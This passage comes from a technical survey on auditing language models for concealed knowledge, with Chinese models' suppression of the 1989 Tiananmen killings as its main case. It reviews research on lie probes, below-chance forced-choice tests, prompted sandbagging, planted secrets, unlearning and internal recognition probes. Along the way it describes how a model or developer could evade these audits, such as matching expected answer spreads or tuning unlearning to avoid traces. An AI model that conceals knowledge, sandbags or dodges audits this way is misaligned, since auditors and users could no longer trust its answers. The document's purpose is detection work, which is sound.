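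This test compares a model before and after training, so the auditor doesn't have to find a language or wording in which the concealment fails. It can distinguish concealment from ignorance even if the model's answers before training all agree. If training brings out no facts, however, the auditor can't tell whether the concealment was too strong or the facts were never in the model.

Rounding the weights to save memory is an even simpler change that can have a similar effect. It adds no information, yet it undid much of the unlearning in Qian and colleagues' experiments. After unlearning with NPO, rounding brought back 82% to 87% of the answers that the three models had stopped giving to direct questions. The researchers argue that unlearning changes each weight so slightly that the original and unlearned weights often round to the same value. With two other unlearning methods, rounding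 recovered nothing from Qwen3 32B, so a developer can guard against this test.

### How the choice of questions affects the result

Casademunt and colleagues did not set out to study uniform concealment, and the way they chose questions favoured leaks over refusals. They had Qwen3 32B answer 960 questions five times each and scored each answer from 0 for false to 100 for correct, with refusals scoring 50. They kept the 100 questions with the lowest averages, using ten to tune the methods and 90 for the test.

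Under this rule, a question that the model always refuses averages 50. One that it answers falsely four times and correctly once averages 20, so it is more likely to stay in the set. The researchers acknowledge that the rule favors false answers over refusals. If they had used questions that the model always refused, the ordinary chat results would have been much worse, and they expect that removing the refusal direction would have undone most of the censorship.

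The rule doesn't exclude questions that the model always answers falsely, because they average 0. But Qwen3 32B revealed 68.8% of the facts in ordinary chat, so its concealment was far from uniform on most of the set. The methods' success on this model mainly shows that they increase existing leaks.

The facts that ordinary chat did not reveal are closer to the harder case. For Qwen3 32B, they made up 31.2% of the total. The sixteen examples reduced this to 14.1%, a net recovery of about 55% of the missing facts. For the smaller model, honesty fine-tuning recovered about 64%. However, many of these facts may have appeared in one or two of the ten ordinary answers but been outnumbered by contradictions.

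The smaller model, DeepSeek-R1 and the other large models played no part in choosing the questions, so the selection affects their results less. But they also leaked in ordinary chat, and nobody had trained any of these models to withhold the facts in text completion or after a series of examples. A developer who wanted uniform concealment would train the model in those settings too.

### Models with planted secrets

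*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) avoids the need for leaks, because its researchers planted the secrets themselves. They built three kinds of model organism:

- The first knows a secret word, such as "gold", and gives hints about it without ever saying it.
- The second follows an instruction that reaches it in coded form, but won't reveal what the instruction says.
- The third, mentioned earlier, knows the user's gender but denies it.

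All three models use the secret in their work, so they would fail a neutral-task comparison. The researchers also trained them to resist direct attempts to extract it. A smaller language model then served as the auditor, guessing the secret after being told what kind to look for.

The auditor succeeded over 90% of the time on the coded instruction and the user's gender when it could write the start of the model's reply or have the model continue the user's message. Guessing would get the gender right half the time. Reading the model's internal states also helped, but less, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without activating the secret.

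The secret word was much harder to extract. The training had strongly suppressed the English word, and the auditor succeeded noticeably more often when asking for the word in another language. So even the concealment of a planted secret was partly tied to one language.

Methods that worked on the planted secrets often failed on the censored models. Continuing the user's message was among the best methods for the planted secrets and the worst for both Qwen3 models. Filling the conversation with examples barely helped with the planted secrets but was among the best methods for the censored models. The two sets of examples differed in content, which may explain part of this. Still, an auditor who chose methods by their success on the planted secrets would have chosen badly for Qwen3.

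The researchers also found that reading the internal states looked unrealistically effective on earlier versions of two of the organisms. They had trained those versions only on the secret, which skewed the internal states toward it, and they corrected this by mixing in unrelated conversations. They acknowledge that a single round of fine-tuning may not reproduce how secrets arise in real models. The secrets are also much simpler than a historical event, which is connected to many people, places and dates.

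### Asking the model to grade its own answers

An auditor can also ask the model whether the false answer it gave is true. Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen3 model its own answers as if another model had written them, and asked it to judge their accuracy. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of untruthful answers the model marks as untruthful and the share of truthful answers it marks as truthful. Random guessing gives 50%.

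| Grader | Qwen3 32B's answers | Qwen3 VL 8B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| Same model, told that another model wrote the answer | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Same model, asked to confess | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Qwen3 32B came close to matching the uncensored grader. It flagged 80.9% of its own untruthful answers and only 8.3% of the truthful ones. The smaller model flagged more of both, but its false alarm rate is uncertain because it gave only about 31 truthful answers, judging from the percentages. When the researchers asked it directly whether its last answer contained inaccurate or biased statements, it did worse than guessing, since it said yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

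Self-grading is a kind of comparison test, because it checks whether the model rejects in one context what it states in another. A contradiction doesn't necessarily reveal the hidden fact. The model might reject the official account because it sounds like propaganda, without knowing what happened. A developer could also train the model to approve the official account when grading it, and the test would then find no contradiction.

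The probes don't depend on the model's stated judgment. The researchers trained them on 306 pairs of examples in which the model made the same true statement after being told to be accurate or inaccurate. None of the pairs concerned Chinese politics, yet the probes did better than guessing on the political answers. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that only 1% of ordinary chat would trigger it, but 43% of Qwen3 32B's truthful political answers did. On the ten tuning questions, both probes had an AUC of only about 0.55, which is hard to reconcile with the better test results. An auditor could use such a probe to rank answers for closer reading but shouldn't rely on a single alarm.

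Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results on the same 90 questions. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts in which falsehoods contradict something stated earlier, then tested them on six models. Every probe reached an AUC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. Part of the improvement may come from an easier test, because they kept only answers that a judge rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. They also required at least 100 answers of each kind per model, but not per question. If the truthful answers came mostly from some questions and the deceptive ones from others, a probe could score well partly by recognising the topic.

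This evaluation needs truthful answers as well as false ones, so it can't include a model that never states the facts. In cases like this one, Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing a statement if it makes the statement once they remove the pressure to deny it. A model that conceals 1989 in every setting would also fail this test, so they could establish its belief only from what they know of its training.

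## What uniform concealment can leave visible in outputs

Even if a model never contradicts itself across languages and phrasings, an auditor can still test it against something outside it, such as the answers other models give, the score expected from random guessing, or the stories an unmodified model writes.

### A gap against other models

Suppose an auditor writes 100 questions about politically sensitive facts, including the killings of 1989, and 100 about neutral facts of similar prominence. The auditor puts all 200 to the audited model and to a reference model that the suspected censorship doesn't affect. The invented figures below are the shares of facts each model states correctly.

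| | Sensitive facts | Neutral facts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 12% | 71% | 59 points |
| Reference model | 68% | 74% | 6 points |

The reference model's results suggest that the sensitive questions are slightly harder, which accounts for 6 points. The rest is specific to the audited model and the sensitive topics:

topic-specific gap = (71 − 12) − (74 − 68) = 53 percentage points

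If the questions are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36 to 70 points. To narrow it much further, the auditor needs to ask about more facts, because repeating the same questions mostly gives more information about the same facts.

Making the answers agree doesn't close this gap, since the audited model could score 12% in every language and wording and still fall 53 points short. Answers that repeat the official account and answers that fluently omit the fact both count as failures, because neither states the fact. The calculation assumes that the sensitive questions are harder by the same amount for both models, which may be wrong if they were trained on very different text.

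The gap shows that something is missing, but not whether the model conceals the facts, has lost them or never learned them. The auditor can rule out the last possibility if the developer has published the model as it was before fine-tuning and that version states the facts.

### Chinese and American models on the same questions

Pan and Xu made the closest real comparison, using refusals as their main measure. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025, in 100 separate conversations per model. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually.

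With Chinese prompts, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals, the Chinese models gave shorter answers on average, which could reflect omissions or a terser style.

The results for accuracy are less clear. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM were both at 8.3%, within the American range. An auditor who looked only for false answers would have found nothing unusual about BaiChuan, the model that refused most.

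Pan and Xu also needed a control, since Chinese models might refuse more for commercial or technical reasons. They classed 30 of their 145 topics as less sensitive. The government permits discussion of these topics, which include the country's top leaders, but censors some viewpoints. The difference between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these 30 topics than on the full set, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain all of the difference on the full set. Because the full set includes the 30 topics, comparing them with the other 115 would have shown a larger contrast.

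Like the Gwangju control, this one doesn't rule out that the model is ignorant. Pan and Xu checked that information on the 30 topics was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, so Chinese text covers these topics better than it covers the events that censors tried to remove from it.

The questions were also asked in English to test this explanation. If gaps in Chinese text caused the refusals, the models should refuse more in Chinese. They did, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This weakens the explanation without excluding it, because a model that learned little about a topic in any language would also do badly in English. The refusals themselves are better evidence of training. A model that only lacks a fact is unlikely to reply that it "can only provide objective information", as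 ChatGLM did.

The timing is also consistent with regulation playing a role. The ChatGLM version in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused less than the later Chinese models. Pan and Xu caution that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain this, and that their study can't establish what caused the refusals.

### Choosing the questions and the reference model

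A censored model can also fail on questions that look neutral. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. An auditor could have put that question in the neutral group. If the model fails many neutral questions for such reasons, its neutral score drops and the topic-specific gap shrinks, even though the model is censoring more.

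The auditor must also decide whether to count false answers as censorship, as Pan and Xu did, or leave them out. Noels and colleagues left them out because a provider is unlikely to steer its model toward making things up. This avoids mistaking ordinary errors for censorship, but it would discard many answers from a model trained to give a false account of 1989. Counting the facts each answer states avoids the problem, because the auditor doesn't have to decide why a fact is absent.

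*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* uses a tighter control than a set of similar topics. It gave ten models requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign country or a fictional one. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. Ignorance is a poor explanation, since a model can't know more about a fictional country than about China. The gap also appeared among open-weight models, which suggests that providers' filters aren't the only cause.

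In the same paper, a request's potential to mobilise people affected refusals more than its political direction did. Models refused mobilising requests more often even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. An auditor who asked only about criticism of the government would therefore miss part of the rule. These results concern what a model will help with, so they don't show whether it knows a particular fact about 1989.

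The calculated gap also depends on the reference model. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found a special reluctance to discuss topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party mainly in Chinese models. The one strong exception was Amazon's Nova, which had a gap of 38 percentage points, possibly because of its training data. If the reference model in the invented example had a gap of 38 points instead of 6, the auditor would calculate a topic-specific gap of 21 points instead of 53. Using several reference models from different developers makes this error less likely.

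The same paper suggests a way to separate political rules from general caution. The Chinese models refused even a plain factual question about what happened at Tiananmen Square, whereas Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more as the wording grew more intense. An auditor should therefore word questions as plainly as possible, so that a cautious reference model doesn't refuse them too.

### Avoiding the right answer

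*The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* describes a test that forensic psychologists use on defendants who claim amnesia. The examiner asks questions about details of the crime and offers two answers to each, one correct and one plausible but wrong. Someone who has really forgotten will guess and get about half right. Someone who is faking often picks the wrong answer on purpose, and may score so far below half that luck is a poor explanation. To score that badly, the person has to recognise the right answers.

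An auditor could give a language model 40 such questions about 1989. A model that knows nothing about it should get about 20 right, and the probability that it gets *k* or fewer right is

P(*X* ≤ *k*) = [C(40, 0) + C(40, 1) + … + C(40, *k*)] / 2⁴⁰

where C(40, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* answers are right. For *k* = 10 the probability is about 0.001. A score of 10 or lower would therefore be strong evidence against ignorance, which a topic-specific gap can't provide. It would also count against complete erasure, because a model with no trace of the facts can't systematically avoid them.

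Two answer options per question work better than many. With ten options, a model that didn't know the answers would get about 4 of the 40 questions right on average, and would get none right about 1.5% of the time. A score of zero would therefore be weaker evidence than a score of 10 with two options.

The calculation assumes that the ignorant model has no preference between the options, which may not hold if it has learned the official account. If the options are that soldiers fired on protesters and that nobody died, a model that learned only the government's version from state media will choose the second every time, and so score far below half even though it never learned the truth. The auditor should therefore ask about details that the official account omits, such as whether students unveiled the Goddess of Democracy on 24 or 30 May. Placing the correct option first in half of the questions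 prevents a preference for the first option from affecting the score.

The bigger weakness is that a model can escape by answering at random, as many people do. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies the test catches 40% to 60% of people who fake a deficit and correctly clears about 95% of those who have or simulate a real one. About 40% of fakers say they chose wrong answers on purpose. Another 45% to 50% mixed right and wrong answers to look like guessers, and the usual score can't identify them.

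Orthey and colleagues looked for other signs of this mixing. They asked students to fake red-green blindness, showed them a red and a green rectangle 100 times, and told them to pick the green one each time. They compared the 73 students who said they had tried to answer randomly with 10,000 simulated guessers. In the standard version, the number of correct answers distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.53, close to chance.

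The order of the answers was more informative. People who try to look random tend to switch between right and wrong too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. In the standard version, counting these switches gave an AUC of 0.69. A language model may not share this habit, and to test for it, the auditor would have to ask all the questions in one conversation so that the model can react to its earlier answers.

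In another version, the researchers made some rectangles more transparent. This made the task look harder, but a truly colour-blind person would still be guessing. The students' accuracy often varied with the apparent difficulty, which gave an AUC of 0.70. An auditor could adapt this idea by making some questions look more political while keeping the options equally hard to guess. An ignorant model should get half of both kinds of question right, while a concealing model might avoid the right answer more often on the ones that look more political.

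### Do language models avoid right answers?

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested whether three small models told to do badly would score below chance. The questions covered physics, law, psychology and economics, with 500 per subject. Each had ten options, so chance performance was 10%. All 12 combinations of model and subject scored above chance, with a low of 15.6%.

Two of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3.5 mini, mostly ignored the instruction and gave the same answers as before. But when Cacioli gave them the clearer task of picking the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's score in economics fell to 2.4% and Phi's to 3.0%. Their earlier failure to score below chance was therefore due to how they responded to the original instruction, not to a lack of ability.

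The third model, Llama 3 8B, did follow the instruction, but mostly by favouring two letters. It chose E for 32% of its answers and F for 26%, regardless of which answer was correct. In physics, this raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points on questions whose correct answer was E. An auditor would have noticed the deception by counting how often the model chose each letter, but not by counting right answers.

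A follow-up, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026), tested two versions of Llama by telling them to work out the right answer and then choose a different one, which is the behaviour the forced-choice test assumes. One model chose the letter I for 99.9% of the questions and the other for 87.4%, so both scored close to 10%. Both also chose I every time when given the answer format without a question, so they seem to have fallen back on a default letter.

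Plainer instructions to do badly left a different trace. The models still did better on questions that were normally easy for them, even while concentrating their answers on a few letters. To use this as a test, an auditor has to know which questions would normally be easy for the model. Measuring difficulty by the average of the two models' results barely changed the findings, so a reference model's results might work instead. But the two models were closely related, and even a model that doesn't know the answers does better on questions whose answers are easy to guess.

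These experiments provide little evidence about a model that a developer has carefully trained to conceal, because they used small models that were only following instructions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) acknowledges that a sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the spread of answer letters that an auditor expects. A model can also decline to choose an answer, which is natural if it was trained to reply that it has no record of the event.

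Below-chance scores may be more likely when the training makes the right answer less probable than it would be for a model that doesn't know it, as GradDiff did in some languages. A developer could prevent this by stopping the training earlier.

### Traces in unrelated stories

Concealment training can also change how a model writes about other topics. *Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, 2026) tested whether an auditor could recognise a concealing model from short stories unrelated to the hidden topic. Such a test would help an auditor who doesn't know which facts to ask about.

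Researchers made Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 12B each hide one of five topics: athletes, politicians, cities, wars or philosophy. The models denied knowing about the topic unless the user supplied a password. The researchers could use the password to confirm that the models still had the knowledge and were concealing it.

The researchers produced the concealment by training and by prompting. In training, they fine-tuned the models on questions about the topic with and without the password, mixed with ordinary instructions. In prompting, they only added an instruction not to reveal anything about the topic. They then collected stories from these models and from the unmodified originals, and trained a small language model to classify which stories came from a concealing model. Half of the test stories came from concealing models, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

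The classifier recognised trained concealment more than 95% of the time, even when the audited model and its hidden topic were both absent from the classifier's training. Prompted concealment was much harder to recognise. Accuracy reached at most 73% in the easiest setting, where the training data included stories from the audited model. When the model and topic were both unfamiliar, the classifier failed in most cases.

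The researchers tested larger models only on prompted concealment, in the easiest setting. The classifier did no better than chance on Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5. It gave every story the same label, and a larger classifier didn't help. In a separate test on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained concealment remained easy to recognise at every size, while prompted concealment became harder to recognise as the models grew. The paper's claim that larger models conceal better therefore applies to prompted concealment, and doesn't show that a large model trained to conceal would escape detection.

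This difference affects which kind of audit to use. A company that runs its own chat service can add a hidden instruction to every conversation, and that instruction may leave little trace in a large model's stories. Downloaded weights don't include the instruction, so any concealment found in them comes from training. Ashok and colleagues recommend giving auditors the weights for this reason.

Two measurements of the writing help explain why trained concealment was easier to spot. The researchers gauged fluency with perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. They also counted the different three-word sequences, which are fewer when a text repeats itself.

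| | Trained concealment | Prompted concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 5.57 ± 5.48 | 4.01 ± 3.95 |
| Different three-word sequences | 228 ± 121 | 314 ± 195 |

On average, the models with trained concealment wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more. The spreads are much larger than these differences, so neither measure is very informative about a single story. The comparison also excludes the untouched models, so it doesn't show how far either kind of concealment departs from normal writing. A shorter story also contains fewer different sequences, even if it isn't repetitive.

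People had difficulty detecting concealment from outputs. Ten computer science graduate students saw labelled examples from a Llama model hiding athletes, then judged ten new outputs for trained concealment and ten for prompted concealment. They were right 70% of the time for the trained kind and 64% for the prompted kind. Agreement between them was poor, at 21.5 for trained concealment and 3.4 for prompted concealment, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. With only 100 judgments for each kind, the difference between 70% and 64% could easily be due to chance.

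### Concealment or damage from fine-tuning?

The classifier may have achieved its high accuracy on trained concealment by recognising the effects of fine-tuning in general, rather than concealment. The trained concealing models had gone through extra fine-tuning, while all the honest stories came from models without it.

The classifier may be detecting fine-tuning rather than concealment, even though it succeeds on unfamiliar models and topics. All the concealing models were trained on the same ordinary instructions, from the Alpaca dataset, with the same settings. If Alpaca's style made every model write plainer or shorter stories, the classifier could recognise that style in a model it had never seen. A fair test would include honest models fine-tuned on the same instructions and on correct answers about the hidden topic. If the classifier flagged those models too, it would be detecting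 fine-tuning.

Ashok and colleagues point out that the classifier sometimes recognised models that had only been prompted to conceal. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and didn't noticeably harm fluency, so this is some evidence that concealment leaves a trace other than damage to the model. But the honest models had no comparable instruction, and an unrelated instruction, such as a request to be polite, might also change how a model writes stories. Comparing the hidden instruction with a harmless one of the same length would test this.

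False alarms would be a serious problem in practice, because nearly every model in public use has been fine-tuned. Suppose 5 of 100 models conceal something, and a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag about ten models, only about half of which would be concealing anything. If it also flagged models for ordinary fine-tuning, it would flag almost all 100. When the researchers tried an older method, which uses a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions, it wrongly classified the unmodified Llama 3 70B as a concealing model.

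### Traces of unlearning

Unlearning leaves similar traces, and two unlearning methods give very different results. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) made four models unlearn hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security, then trained classifiers to tell each unlearned model's answers from those of its original. The table shows how accurate the classifiers were on new questions when they saw only the text of the answers. The exam questions and everyday chat were unrelated to the unlearned knowledge.

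| Model | NPO, exam questions | RMU, unlearned topics | RMU, exam questions | RMU, everyday chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 99.9% | 90.6% | 53.7% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.7% | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.7% | 95.1% | 76.9% | 65.1% |
| Yi 34B | 98.9% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% |

NPO was easy to detect because it did so much damage. After unlearning, Yi 34B answered an ordinary exam question with a string of meaningless placeholder symbols, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 72% to 42%. A developer is unlikely to release such a model, so near-perfect detection here is weak evidence that detection would succeed on a product that works well. Qwen2.5 14B is more informative because its score fell only from 78% to 72% and the classifier still recognised it 99.7% of the time.

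RMU did less harm, lowering general knowledge scores by 1 to 4 points. On the small Zephyr model, detecting it from unrelated text worked barely better than chance. Chen and colleagues report that RMU was easier to detect in larger models. *Seamless Deception* found that detection got harder with size only for concealment by instruction, while RMU changes the weights, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. The RMU trend also comes from one model of each size, drawn from four different families and with different unlearning settings for each, so size may not be the cause.

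The classifier's accuracy also depended on its training examples. When the researchers trained it only on answers about the unlearned topics, its accuracy on unrelated questions after RMU fell to between 52% and 61%. An auditor without the original model can't collect matching answers, so a practical detector must work on models it wasn't trained on. Chen and colleagues tested this for RMU with classifiers that read the model's internal states. Those trained on Zephyr, Qwen or Yi were 75% to 99% accurate on the other models' answers, but one trained on Llama was only 49% to 58% accurate. Because these classifiers needed white-box access, the results don't show whether one that reads only text would transfer as well.

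Like *Seamless Deception*, this study lacks a control group of models fine-tuned for an ordinary purpose. It compares unlearned models only with the untouched originals. Both studies also apply the training to a finished model. A developer who mixed the concealment examples into the model's normal fine-tuning from the start might do less damage, and there would be no earlier finished version to compare the model with.

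A reliable trace in a model's outputs would be evidence that the model had learned a fact, provided the trace came from suppressing that fact and not from some other change. A model that never learned the fact would need no training to suppress it. The trace wouldn't distinguish concealment from erasure, since both involve training and either could affect the model's writing.

A trace in a story about dragons also wouldn't tell the auditor which topic to investigate. Chen and colleagues took a step towards finding the topic by examining the probabilities that a model assigns to its next word. On unlearned topics, NPO often made the models give almost all the probability to one word, while RMU made them spread it more evenly than before. Using four measures based on these probabilities, the researchers correctly identified whether a question was about an unlearned topic more than 70% of the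 time. One of the measures compares the model with its original, so the auditor would need the original model too.

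## What internal probes can read when the answers agree

Once a model's answers about 1989 match those of a model that never learned of the killings, an auditor learns little by asking more questions. With white-box access, the auditor can still examine how the model produces its answers. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and passes it through a few dozen layers that each revise the list. The final list determines the probability of each possible next token. A concealing model and an ignorant one can pass through different states and still produce the same probabilities.

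### How different states give the same answer

Suppose a model's state in the middle layers consists of only two numbers. One tracks how strongly the model leans towards denying any knowledge of an event, and the other tracks how strongly it recognises the event. The later layers use the first number and discard the second.

| | Denial | Recognition | Probability of "I have no record" |
|---|---|---|---|
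| Concealing model | 3 | 2 | 95% |
| Ignorant model | 3 | 0 | 95% |

The two models' probabilities agree because they depend only on the denial number (1/(1 + *e*⁻³) is about 0.95). A probe that reads the recognition number gives 2 for one model and 0 for the other. The limit on black-box tests covers only what an auditor can learn from transcripts, so it doesn't apply to this reading.

Finding an internal difference between two models is easy but proves little, because separately trained models differ internally regardless of which facts they encode. The auditor needs a probe reading that depends on whether a model encodes the fact in question, and on little else.

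Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained such a reading from the two models that denied having the same hidden goal. They removed the models' written reasoning, so that the transcripts had the same structure, and applied a probe they had trained on other kinds of falsehood. The probe separated the lying model's denials from the honest model's with an AUC of 0.995. At a fixed alarm threshold, it flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones. The result comes from one pair of models with a planted goal, but it shows that a probe can use models' internal states to tell apart identical denials.

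However, lie probes, including those that Casademunt and colleagues ran on Qwen3's censored answers, work only when the model says something false. The fluent omission contains nothing false, and a bare refusal makes no statement about 1989. Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude misleading but true statements from what their probe should detect. An auditor who wants to know whether the model holds a fact, regardless of its answer, needs another kind of probe.

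### A recognition test borrowed from forensics

In the Concealed Information Test, an examiner reads out several possible details of a crime, only one of them real, and measures a bodily response such as sweating. If a burglar stole a watch, the examiner might name a ring, a camera, a watch and a laptop. Someone uninvolved should respond similarly to all four, while the burglar should respond more strongly to the watch. The test doesn't depend on the person's answers, unlike the forced-choice test for faked amnesia, which a person can defeat by picking answers at random.

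Dingeto adapted this test to language models in September 2026. His method, Probe of Internal Recognition, replaces the bodily response with the model's internal states:

1. The auditor gives the model a multiple-choice question and records its internal state at the last token of each option.
2. The auditor repeats this for questions that the model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to conceal. For each one, the auditor subtracts the average state of the wrong options from the state of the correct option. The average of these differences is the recognition direction, *w*.
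3. For a new question, the auditor projects each option's state onto *w*, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. The option with the highest score is the one the model recognises as correct.

If *x*ⱼ is the state for option *j*, its score is

*r*ⱼ = *x*ⱼ · *w*

The subtraction in the second step removes whatever a question's options have in common. For a question about Tiananmen Square, all the options share the political topic, so it mostly cancels out.

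To flag concealment, Dingeto compares the recognised option with the one the model gave:

*D* = max *r* − *r*(output)

*D* is zero if the model gives the option it recognises most strongly, and large if it strongly recognises one option but gives another.

### An example with four dates

Suppose again that a state has two numbers instead of the thousands in a real one. On one calibration question, the correct option has the state (3, 1) and the wrong options average (1, 1), a difference of (2, 0). On a second question, the states are (4, 3) and (2, 1), a difference of (2, 2). The average of the two differences is *w* = (2, 1).

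The auditor then asks on which date in 1989 students unveiled the Goddess of Democracy. The correct answer is 30 May.

| Option | State | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 May | (2, 1) | 5 |
| 24 May | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 18 May | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 6 May | (1, −1) | 1 |

If the model answers "24 May", *D* is 5 − 2 = 3. A model that never learned the date might have scores of 2, 2, 1 and 1, so *D* would be at most 1 whichever option it gives.

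A model that replies "I have no record" hasn't given any of the options, so the auditor can't calculate *D*. The auditor can still use the highest, or peak, score, which here would be 5 for the concealing model and 2 for the ignorant one. Dingeto uses the peak score for open questions, which have no ready-made options, so he samples candidate answers from the model. In one model trained to conceal, the peak score separated hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.776.

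Sampling candidate answers would fail on a model that conceals uniformly, because the true answer would never appear among the samples. But an auditor checking for a particular political fact already knows the true answer and can add it to the candidates.

Calibration takes little data. In Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, a direction found from ten known questions picked out concealed answers 82% of the time, and using up to 160 questions made almost no difference. A direction from one set of questions also worked on another, though it did 1 to 5 percentage points worse. An auditor could therefore calibrate the probe on neutral questions that the model answers freely, then apply it to questions about 1989. Dingeto's question sets cover academic subjects, trivia and hazardous science, so it is unknown how well the direction would transfer to censored political facts.

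### Recognition after concealment and after unlearning

Dingeto first instructed eight models from five families to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. The probe identified the hidden correct option on 70% to 87% of these questions, depending on the model. On questions the models couldn't answer correctly, it identified the correct option 28% to 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four options. This lower range is the baseline for the rest of his results, since a probe that detects no hidden answer should score about the same.

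He then tested four versions of Gemma 2 9B that had been trained to conceal, two of his own and two from other researchers.

| Concealing model | Recognition of hidden answers | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly only after a trigger phrase | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Imitates a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Answers correctly only after a password | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Circuit-broken (training disrupts its answers on dangerous topics) | 0.90 | about 0.30 |

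The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.85 to 0.93 for concealment, which leaves out the imitator. For uniform concealment, the imitator may be the most relevant of the four, because its errors are meant to look like those of a model that knows less. Its score of 0.63 is still well above the baseline (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.74). The score may be lower partly because of which questions the imitator got wrong. A weaker model fails mainly on hard questions, and Gemma may have known those answers less firmly to begin with. Across all the questions whose answers the imitator knew, hidden or not, recognition was 0.81.

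Unlearning had a different effect. These tests used questions on hazardous science, and RMU and NPO are the unlearning methods described earlier.

| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, RMU | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NPO | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 0.91 | 0.46 | not given |
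| Zephyr 7B, NPO | 0.91 | 0.51 | not given |

For Gemma and Qwen, the probe did about as well as it did on questions the models had never been able to answer. In the Zephyr model, some recognition seems to have survived NPO, and Dingeto describes the drop as partial. His main finding is the contrast with the first table. A model that hides an answer and a model that has lost it may both answer wrongly, but the probe detects the answer only in the first.

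The loss also spread to neighbouring subjects. When Dingeto made Gemma unlearn only cybersecurity, recognition in that subject fell below its baseline, but it also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. He calls the drop specific to cybersecurity, and biology and chemistry did remain readable, but similar losses could undermine the Gwangju control here too.

A low reading doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone. RMU disrupts the states that the probe reads, so the fact might survive in a form that the recognition direction doesn't detect. In Skow and colleagues' tests, models kept much of their access to the knowledge in other languages after RMU, so an auditor should repeat the reading in several languages before concluding that a fact has been erased. Dingeto claims only that no prompt, password or trigger recovers the knowledge, and accepts that light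 further training can bring some of it back.

### Telling a hidden answer from an unknown one

Dingeto also tested how well *D* separates hidden answers from unknown ones. The table shows the AUC of *D* alongside the earlier black-box results, which use cues such as how the model spreads its probability over the options.

| Concealing model | Internal probe | Black-box cues | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
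| Trigger phrase | 0.718 | 0.645 | not given |
| Password | 0.892 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.848 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

The probe did better than the other detector on two models and about as well on the third. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, so the internal states contain some information that the outputs lack. The rows are hard to compare because Dingeto used one layer for the first model and several for the others, and also used different questions.

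An AUC of 0.718 is too low to judge a single answer, since the probe would rank a hidden answer below an unknown one more than a quarter of the time. But an auditor can ask a censored model about many details of the same event. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width and the questions were independent, averaging *D* over 20 questions would raise the AUC to about 0.995. The real gain would be smaller, because questions about one event aren't independent and averaging doesn't remove an error that shifts every score from a model.

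Black-box cues did well on the password-locked and circuit-broken models because those models gave their wrong answers with low confidence. A model that knows the date is 30 May might normally give that answer a probability of 95%. If it conceals the date by putting 35% on "24 May" and dividing the rest among the other options, its unusually low confidence reveals the concealment. If it puts 95% on "24 May", the probabilities have the same shape as in an honest answer. The internal score for 30 May can be high in both cases.

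Dingeto tested this on Gemma by sorting its deceptive answers by confidence. The black-box detector's AUC fell from 0.99 on the least confident answers to 0.68 on the most confident, while the probe's stayed near 0.95. The experiment covers one model that was following an instruction to deceive.

It also compares deceptive answers with honest, correct ones. To detect uniform concealment, we need to compare them with answers from a model that doesn't know. Such a model is often unsure, so a wrong answer could instead look suspicious because it is too confident. Black-box cues should work least well on a concealing model whose confidence matches that of an ignorant one. Dingeto didn't build a model to test that case directly.

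### "I don't know" in five languages

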